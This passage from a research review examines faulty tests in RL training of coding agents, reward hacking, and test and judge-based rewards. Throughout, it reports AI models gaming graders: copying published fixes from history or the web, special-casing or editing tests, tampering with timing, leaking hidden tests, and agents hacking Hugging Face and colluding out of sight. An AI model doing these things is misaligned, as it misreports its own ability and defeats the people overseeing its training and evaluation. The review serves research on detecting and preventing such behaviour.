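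This comparison doesn't separate the effects of weak tests, overly strict tests and inadequate gold patches, because the second set included tasks with each of these faults. It may also understate the benefit of the audit, because 657 tasks in the second set had passed it. They were included because too few R2E-Gym tasks had failed.

The researchers' other comparison isolates the effect of the tests. They trained the model twice on 4,889 tasks whose original tests were weak, once with those tests and once with stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. Yet it passed fewer of its training tasks. By step 250, it had passed 29.0% of them in all eight rollouts of a group, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the original tests, which probably accepted some wrong solutions.

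These results come from one run per setting, and Liu and colleagues found that scores could vary by about 2 points between runs of the same recipe. The checkpoints within a run are also not independent, so leading at all of them is weaker evidence than leading in five separate runs. The best model trained on the audited tasks beat the one trained on R2E-Gym's unaltered tasks by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but both scored 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

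An early version of Rajan's audit called for an experiment comparing training on faulty and repaired tasks with equal computation. Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and registered the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises for 400 steps. The reward came either from MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise, or from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Each version was run with five random seeds.

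On exercises kept out of training, the model trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Two other small models also showed no important loss from the weaker original tests. Yet those tests had accepted enough wrong code to inflate the training reward by 8.37 points, which could have done harm.

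If a grader randomly reverses 15% of its results, a correct program earns an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one earns 0.15. Training still favours the correct program, but more slowly. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors did little damage up to that rate. Weak tests, however, accept the same wrong program every time, so it earns a reward of 1, just like a correct program, and more rollouts do not average the error away.

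Several differences between the experiments could reconcile their results, including the share of tasks with weak tests. In their comparison of weak and strengthened tests, Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests their agent had flagged as too weak. Zhang used a general selection of exercises, many of which already had adequate tests, which would dilute any harm from the weak ones.

The wrong programs may also have been closer to correct than the Pillow patch was. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the new, generated ones, and confirmed an error in 47.57%. Many of the others may have failed because of quirks in the new tests, in which case those tests rejected some acceptable code. A short program that fails only on an unusual input still contains most of the right solution, so the model may learn something useful when it is rewarded,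 whereas it learns nothing about inverting images from a patch that leaves Pillow's image unchanged.

Zhang's models may not have trained long enough to exploit the weak tests, either. False acceptances were as common in the first few training steps as later, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have reinforced existing errors without teaching the models to look for new ones. An agent with 100 turns in a repository has many more ways to find a shortcut.

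Chance may explain some of the gap, because Liu and colleagues relied on single runs, while Zhang used five seeds and a preregistered analysis. Faulty tests probably do moderate harm when they affect most of the training tasks, and very little when they affect a minority of simple ones. Repeating the comparison of weak and strengthened tests with several seeds would be the most direct check.

### Repairing the tests

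The easiest remedy is to discard faulty tasks, but it's wasteful. Liu and colleagues kept only 42% of the tasks that had passed the standard checks. They would have kept fewer if they had not rewritten 1,233 issue descriptions that left out something the tests required.

One of these came from Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The original issue required Cookiecutter to keep existing files when a user's script failed, but the tests also required this when a template failed. The rewritten issue covered both cases. Rewriting the issue doesn't suit tests that require a particular implementation, because the description would have to reveal the solution.

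Strengthening weak tests improves the reward without discarding the task, but the new tests must not reject correct solutions. Liu and colleagues let their agent add only checks that followed from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. In one task, the original test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list because Python treats the 1 as an error message rather than as the expected length. The agent replaced the line with a check for the list's exact contents.

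The agent produced new tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. Like the original tests, all of them passed on the gold patch and failed on the unrepaired code. This doesn't show whether the new tests reject wrong fixes, and the researchers had added a check for that on only 20 tasks.

Models also make many mistakes when they write tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. One would pass only if Django's `escape()` function decoded special characters in web pages, but the function is meant to encode them. Using such tests as a reward would have penalised correct solutions. Liu and colleagues' agent had a higher success rate partly because it could run its tests on the gold patch and correct them before submitting. Their figure also counts finished tasks, while Rajan's counts individual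 tests.

Repaired tests need to be run, because a model asked to approve them can be wrong. In Rajan's first set of repairs, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later used newer models, ran every test on both the gold patch and the wrong one, and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith rollouts. Each of these tests rejects a known wrong patch, but other wrong patches may still pass.

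In the most thorough repair so far, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems that automated audits had flagged in 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. That is about two hours per flagged task, or about $200 at $100 an hour, which is as much as some vendors charge for a new task. Including other rounds of changes, the project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

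When an engineer changed a task's description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new description. Dan and colleagues accepted the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This guards against false rejection, since it shows that someone can pass by following the instructions. The engineers did not write new tests, so the team discarded 33 tasks whose tests were too weak and repaired only one. One discarded task asked for a cache, a temporary store for data, but its tests would have accepted a cache that never stored anything.

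Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the tests can still be rejecting its correct solutions on very few of them. But when Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass the tests with wrong patches on 100 of the repaired tasks, it succeeded on 23. One of these tasks asked for code that rewrites database-style queries, and the tests accepted a table containing the answers to the 16 queries they used.

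## What happens when models learn to exploit the tests?

A model can earn a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. If such a shortcut exists, reinforcement learning makes it more common, because training reinforces every rollout that uses it and passes. A rare trick can become the model's usual approach within a few hundred updates.

### How a rare shortcut becomes common

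Most of the public training tasks that Liu and colleagues used for Arctic-SWE came with the project's full version history, including the later commit that fixed the bug, so an agent could look up the answer offline. In one run with a 9-billion-parameter model where the history had not been removed, about 5% of rollouts searched it for commits made after the starting version at step 10, and 99% did so by step 200. The searches raised average reward by 0.30.

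The formula that Wen and colleagues applied to sound reasoning also describes this growth. Let q be the share of rollouts that use a shortcut, d the amount by which it raises the pass rate, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, GRPO's average advantage is (1 − q)d/σ for rollouts with the shortcut and −qd/σ for those without it. Suppose ordinary attempts pass 40% of the time and the shortcut raises this to 70%:

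| Rollouts that use the shortcut | Average advantage with it | Average advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.58 | −0.03 |
| 50% | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 95% | +0.03 | −0.61 |

At first, training strongly favours the few rollouts that use a shortcut to pass the tests and hardly affects the others. Once the shortcut is common, honest attempts score below average and training discourages them. Even a shortcut that starts out rare can spread this way, because a model that tried it only once in 1,000 rollouts would still do so about 44 times in the 43,520 rollouts used to train Arctic-SWE's best 4B model.

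A shortcut also spreads faster if it works on many tasks. Searching the history works on every task where the history still contains the fix, so training reinforces it repeatedly, but the one-line alias that passed Amaranth's tests is useless in any other project. This may be one reason the weak tests in Zhang's experiment did so little harm.

Removing a repository's history may not stop a model from looking up later fixes. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba whose developers had applied the standard protections. Late in RL, the model began to download the missing history from the internet. The developers then blocked commands that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool.

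When a model learns to exploit a test, the result can look like a breakthrough. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes one of the company's RL runs, whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough to lead the public ranking. The developers became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same improvement, and they traced the jump to an exploit. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can correct an inflated benchmark score by testing again in a sealed harness, but must retrain a model that has learned to look up answers.

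### Finding the answer, special-casing and altering the grader

Models can exploit the tests by finding the reference fix or the hidden tests instead of working out a solution. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, Cursor, June 2026) used an auditing model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history. In a task from another benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, but the sandbox had a newer version that worked correctly. The agent inferred that the bug had already been fixed and began searching for the fix.

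Special-casing means writing code that gives the right result only in the tests. Among the training rollouts for SWE-agent-LM-32B, Rajan found a patch that skipped the exact path its test checked. In an attack on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 5.5 added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two used in the tests.

An agent may alter how it is graded by editing or deleting a failing test, or by returning an object whose equality check always returns true. METR has reported that o3 tampered with a timing function so that a scoring program measured the wrong speed.

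Comparing a patch's behaviour with that of the gold patch can reveal special-casing but not copying, because a copied fix behaves correctly. Rajan found that very few of the leading models' passing patches on DeepSWE were wrong, but this isn't evidence that the models wrote the correct ones unaided.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the tendency to exploit tests by altering them to contradict the instructions. In one task, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. They told the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and in the strictest version of the instructions, they told it to stop if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, and the ideal score is 0%.

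The researchers built two versions of each task. One changes one expected value in the tests. The other keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so a model can't pass both by ordinary means, even if it treats the tests as the real specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with a changed value.

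The models also differed in how they cheated. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, and sometimes wrote functions that counted their own calls and changed their output based on the count.

These rates do not measure how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks, which usually have an honest solution. But similar contradictions occur in training, because some tests reject correct fixes. If a model cannot guess what such tests require, cheating may be the only way to earn a reward. Overly strict tests could therefore encourage reward hacking as well as waste good solutions, though none of these studies tested that possibility.

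### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

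| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

If METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, it may underestimate the model, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. All three methods also depend on METR detecting the cheating.

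METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The same problem affects any automatically graded evaluation. The US standards agency NIST warns that evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in their tasks, because models may have learned to exploit such loopholes during training.

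### Does the habit spread?

Models that learn to cheat on one kind of task can also cheat on another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest rate of hacking, which rose from 4% before training to 41% after SFT and RL. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL, so most of the increase came from RL.

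The trained models then attempted HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 5–40% looked like exploits, depending on the model. The models now wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of overriding the checker. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the score rather than one trick.

A study from Anthropic, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, suggests that learning to exploit tests can affect a model's behaviour well beyond them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the study. A model learned to reward hack in coding environments of the kind Anthropic uses to train its products. When the researchers examined its behaviour in other situations, they found that deception, interference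 with monitoring and sabotage of safety research had all become much more common. RLHF removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

Another method, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, and the model still learns the hacks. The intended explanation is that the model is following instructions when it uses them, so training does not reinforce disobedience or deception. However, Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the method works. Later research has found gaps in the method, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one of several defences. It also does not make the reward more accurate, so the model may still learn to look up fixes instead of repairing bugs.

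Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened monitoring and review, and judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of sessions. That figure does not show that reward hacking in training caused the behaviour.

In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days and coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's investigators (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Rogero says the agents were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting such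 cheats.

### Which defences work?

Removing the answers works well when it is thorough. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B make 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro problems with access to the repository history and the network, and 60 without access to either. The number of attempts that exploited a leak fell from 19 to 0, and the share of problems solved fell from 65% to 50%.

Jain made the same changes in Cursor's harness. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The auditing model had found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, used a published fix. Closing the leaks lowered its score by only 14.1 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without the fix. In training, a rollout that used a published fix would earn a reward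 without giving the model practice at finding the bug.

Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers considered a complete network block unreasonable because agents need to install software and read documentation. Liu and colleagues, and Jain, compromised by blocking everything except software package downloads through a controlled connection. The Qwen developers say their narrower block eliminated the hacking they had seen, but they base this on reading rollouts and don't report how often hacking occurred.

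Developers also have to confirm that a protection is active. In an earlier Arctic-SWE run, the step meant to remove the history failed without an error message, and the team noticed only after 240 training steps. Its system now checks that the history is gone before each rollout starts.

In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, honest tasks. Part of the drop in cheating was inevitable, because a model can almost never satisfy a contradictory test that it can't read. Letting the model read the tests but not change them preserved more of its honest performance and stopped it from editing the tests, but didn't stop it from special-casing them. Hiding tests also doesn't work if the model can find a copy elsewhere. In 13 of the 19 exploits that Liu and colleagues found, the agent had read the hidden tests.

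Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests, which the model never receives, only slightly improved the detection of reward hacking, while a language-model judge was very effective in clear cases.

Another approach is to have a model attack the graders before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used an agent to search its coding model's training environments for leaks and weaknesses. The agent found many that the developers had neither seen in training nor covered in their cleanup. The developers repaired the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no more. Rajan cites a similar project in which repeated attacks and repairs cut Claude Opus 5's success at cheating on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. Even when the attacker finds nothing more, a model that improves during training may find a weakness it missed.

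Instructions can make a large difference as well. Zhong and colleagues compared a prompt that asked the model to pass all the tests with one that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They also tried giving the model a formal way to end the task and ask for human help:

| Defence | Model and test | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| History removed and network restricted | Qwen3.8-27B, SWE-bench Pro | 32% | 0% |
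| Graders repaired after attacks | Claude Opus 5, told to attack Terminal-Bench | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Option to ask for human help | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for human help | o3, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

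The option to ask for help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions don't reliably prevent hacking either. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

The instructions were tested on finished models, and RL could undo their effect. If 1% of rollouts still cheat and earn a reward, training will favour that 1%, just as it favoured the 5% that searched the history. Removing the answers and repairing the graders are safer during training because they take away the reward for cheating. An option to stop could also help during training, but only if developers reward the model for using it when a task is impossible.

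### Do newer models hack less?

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark in which more capable models cheated less.

Jain's 2026 results show the opposite trend for Claude. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of problems in several programming languages, closing the leaks lowered scores by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8, all at the highest reasoning effort. The OpenAI models showed no such increase, as GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. These losses don't measure how often a model hacks, because a model that looks up every answer but could solve most of the problems anyway would lose little, and closing the network may also prevent some legitimate work.

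How much a model hacks also depends on the task. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing in Jain's comparison, but METR found that it tried to hack in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode. Rogero cites research in which models that behaved well on standard tasks began to hack on harder versions. A low hacking rate on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on the long, difficult tasks developers now train on.

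Even a real fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI noticed and reported it. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR says, that could be because they have learned to avoid detection.

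## Can learned judges and rubrics cover what tests miss?

Tests measure only part of what makes a patch good, even when they are accurate and nobody has cheated on them. Some developers therefore add a language-model judge, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria. In two experiments, training with both tests and a judge raised coding scores by two to three percentage points over training with tests alone. But both teams measured that gain with more tests, so it is still unclear whether judges improve the qualities that tests don't measure.

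### What a passing patch can lack

Suppose a programmer repairs `kernS` by copying forty lines into it from elsewhere in SymPy. Every test passes, but anyone who later changes those lines must find and change both copies. Tests of a program's results can't detect this duplication, confusing names, or a design that ignores the project's conventions. They can also miss security problems. Code that builds a database query by pasting in whatever a user types can return the right results in every test and still let an attacker delete the data. A patch may also pass because its author and the tests' author misunderstood the request in the same way.

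METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates how often such problems matter. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified issues, and 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 issues in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

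The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did.

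Some patches failed on style or project standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the issue. Better tests would have caught some of these patches, so half is too high an estimate of how often good tests miss bad code. The mix of faults also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

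Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require. The study covers only three projects and no model from 2026.

### Four ways to combine tests and a judge

Let T be 1 if a patch passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, and let J be the judge's score, from 0 to 1. Developers can combine them into a reward R in several ways:

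| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| The judge scores only patches that pass | R = T × J |
| Weighted sum | R = wT + (1 − w)J |
| The judge replaces missing tests | R = T if the task has tests, otherwise R = J |
| The judge also scores each of n steps | R = T + λ(j₁ + … + jₙ)/n |

Here w is the weight given to the tests, jᵢ is the judge's score for step i, and λ sets how much the step scores count.

With the weighted sum, a bad choice of w can reward good writing more than working code. Suppose a plain patch passes the tests and gets 0.2 from the judge, while a well-written patch fails the tests and gets 0.9. With R = 0.7T + 0.3J, the plain patch earns 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 and the well-written one earns 0.27. Lower weights on the tests reverse the order:

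| Weight on tests | Weight on judge | Plain patch that works | Well-written patch that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

If the judge scores the failing patch higher by d (0.7 here), that patch wins whenever w is below d/(1 + d), which is about 0.41 in this case. Since d can't exceed 1, a failing patch can't win if w is above 0.5.

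A high weight on the tests gives less protection under GRPO than these figures suggest, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight patches in a group fail the tests, and the judge gives one of them 0.9 and the others 0.2. The rewards are only 0.27 and 0.06, but the higher-scoring patch gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single passing patch would get if tests were the only reward. The judge's scores alone also determine the advantages when all eight patches pass.

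This can be useful, since a good judge can recognise which failed attempt came closest. It also means that on very hard or very easy tasks, the model learns only what the judge rewards. Using T × J avoids this problem for failed groups, because every patch in them scores zero, but the model then can't learn from near misses.

### Choosing among finished patches

A judge can help without further training the agent, by picking the best of several attempts. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. One used the project's existing tests together with new tests that a second agent wrote for each issue. The other used a judge that read the record of each attempt and answered YES or NO to whether it was correct. Each attempt's score was the judge's probability of YES divided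 by the combined probability of YES and NO.

The hybrid method first discards the patches that the judge scored low. It then ranks the rest by the number of new tests each one passes plus the judge's score. That score is at most 1, so it mainly breaks ties.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Judge and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
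| Hybrid, without first discarding low scores | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice every time | 64.4% |

The combination works because the two methods make different mistakes. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patch from the best-ranked wrong one, so many patches tied. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The judge could separate tied patches, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. When Jain and colleagues gave a judge only the final patch, the share of problems solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, although the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed.

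The judge marked one failed attempt at a SymPy issue as correct. It focused most on passages where the agent claimed to have reproduced the bug, handled the edge cases and found a working fix. A model trained with RL against this judge could get higher rewards by writing confident summaries.

### Training with a judge

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on agents' rollouts labelled by whether the tests passed, then used its score J as part of the reward for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A rollout that resolved the issue earned 1 + J, one that didn't earned J, and an unfinished one earned J − 0.5, so a failing patch could at best tie with a working one. Apart from the penalty for not finishing, this reward is twice the weighted sum with equal weights.

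| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge alone | Not stated | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests and judge | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| A less reliable judge alone | Not stated | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The judge alone did about as well as the tests on the three benchmarks where both scores are available. It produced faster improvement at first but less later in training. This is encouraging for projects without usable tests, although developers would still need tests on other projects to label the judge's training data.

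A judge that is good at picking patches can still be too unreliable for RL training. In an early comparison, two judges were almost equally good at choosing the best of several patches, raising scores by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. Choosing the best patch only requires the judge to score a correct one highest, while RL uses the scores of all the rollouts.

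Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures. One is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The other is calibration, or how well scores match the actual share of correct rollouts. For example, about 90% of the rollouts that a well-calibrated judge scores at 0.9 are correct. Their final judge had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on rollouts from two Qwen3-Coder models, so it ranked a wrong rollout above a correct one in more than a fifth of such pairs. The judge that wrecked training was worse on both measures, so the comparison can't separate the effects of AUC and calibration. GRPO-style training cancels any error that raises every score in a group equally, which suggests that the harm comes from errors that differ within a group.

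Because this judge's labels came from test results, it learned to predict whether a patch would pass and was not directly trained to favor readable or secure code. It probably helped by distinguishing among rollouts with the same test result.

### Rubrics written for one issue

A rubric can cover qualities that test results don't. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each issue and the surrounding code, then writes a rubric for that issue. The criteria can specify which files or functions are relevant, what kind of change is needed and what the change must preserve. They can also require the agent to avoid repeating useless checks and to finish within a reasonable number of steps.

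During training, a judge scores the whole rollout against this rubric after it ends. The reward is a weighted sum in which the weight on the tests, γ, is always above one half. A passing rollout therefore earns at least 2γ − 1 more than any failing one, which is 0.4 if γ is 0.7. Han and colleagues compared this reward with tests alone, starting RL from the same SFT models:

| Model | After SFT | RL with tests alone | RL with tests and rubric |
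|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The rubric improved both models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 2.5 points and cut the text they wrote per issue by about 10%. But training on tests alone made the 4B model worse, so part of the rubric's apparent benefit for that model may come from a weak test-only recipe. The score gain is also only slightly larger than the roughly 2-point variation between runs in Arctic-SWE.

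The same judge can score individual steps while the agent is in use. The agent proposes several next actions, and the judge scores how promising each one is. The probability of choosing an action becomes proportional to its original probability times exp(βu), where u is the judge's score and β sets the judge's influence. Suppose the agent gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, the judge scores them 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 2. The probabilities become 31% and 69%.

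Guided steps raised the 30B model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel and choosing one raised it to 69.9%, but took 63.8 minutes per issue instead of 36.5. For the 4B model, guided steps added only 1.8 points. Han and colleagues did not use step scores to reward individual steps during RL, so the evidence for using them to guide a finished agent is stronger than the evidence for using them as a reward.

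A rubric that names the expected files can also be too strict, like the tests that OpenAI criticises for checking one specific change. If it requires a repair in one function, it could penalise a better repair elsewhere.

### Models that write tests

Another option is to have a model write tests and let a computer run them. The model still has to interpret the request, but an agent can't influence the result by describing its work persuasively. A generated test can also be reused on every attempt at the same task.

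More tests don't necessarily give a better answer, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when choosing the program that passes the most generated tests is reliable. Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect test. If correct programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one, their average lead per test is:

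μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If p is 0.7, a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, then μ is 0.36, and adding tests makes the choice more reliable. If p is 0.3, a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, then μ is −0.09. Wrong programs then pass more tests on average than correct ones, and adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely. The formula assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic when one model writes them all.

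Wang and colleagues used this result to train one model both to write programs and to test them. A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose the model writes eight programs, three of them correct. A test that accepts those three and one wrong program scores 4. A test that accepts all eight scores 0, so the model gains nothing from writing trivial tests. A test that rejects one correct program and accepts two wrong ones scores −2.

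This method needs no reference programs, but needs some trusted tests to identify correct programs. After training on 4,500 problems, the 7B and 14B versions wrote correct programs 5.3% more often. When they also used their own tests to choose among several programs, the improvement was 9.0%.

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn of a similar loop without a judge. The model writes a program, writes tests for it and revises the program after reading the results. The reward for each new program is the change in the share of reference tests passed, and the reward for each set of tests is the share that a known correct solution passes. The reward for the tests does not count towards the program before them, because otherwise the model could increase its reward by writing a trivial program that is easy to test. With up to eight turns, rewarding each turn as well as the result,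 rather than the result alone, raised the score on LiveCodeBench from 36.1% to 37.7% and on CodeContests from 27.4% to 30.4%.

Repository issues are harder because an agent can make the same mistake in its patch and its test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns the patch and the test to separate agents. The test agent reads the issue and the unrepaired code but never the patch. Its test must fail on the unrepaired code, and the repair agent can't change the test. In one Django task, the repair agent checked the type of an option only when the option wasn't empty. The test used an empty list, which should have caused an error, and the repair agent then corrected the condition.

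Both agents started from the same Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The test agent was trained first on a stronger model's rollouts, then with RL. In RL, a test received a reward only if it failed on the original code and passed on the gold patch. The reward was 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how well the test separated correct patches from wrong ones. Before training, the agent wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the gold patch for 22.2% of issues. After training, it did so for 62.2%.

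| Tests available to the repair agent | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| From the untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| From the trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| From GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Repair agents did worse with feedback from poor tests than with no feedback. With good tests, they solved more issues, but they also used extra computation, and using that computation differently might have produced some of the gain. Generated tests were also a slightly worse training reward than reference tests, with the trained repair agent reaching 70.9% using generated tests and 72.6% using reference tests.

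A test agent's tests may still cover too little of the request. On SWE-bench Pro, where issues typically have more fail-to-pass tests, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's tests raised it to 73.4%. The Qwen test agent, trained only on Python, wrote a valid test for 66.7% of Rust issues but only 2.4% of Java issues. Even perfect tests would not assess the code's readability or design.

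### How judges fail

A stronger judge misapplies a rubric's criteria less often but can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with answers to medical questions. After RL with a strong judge, a panel of leading models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same kind preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded complete coverage but did too little to penalise long-winded, inaccurate or irrelevant answers. A code rubric that rewards thorough error handling and comments could produce similar bloat.

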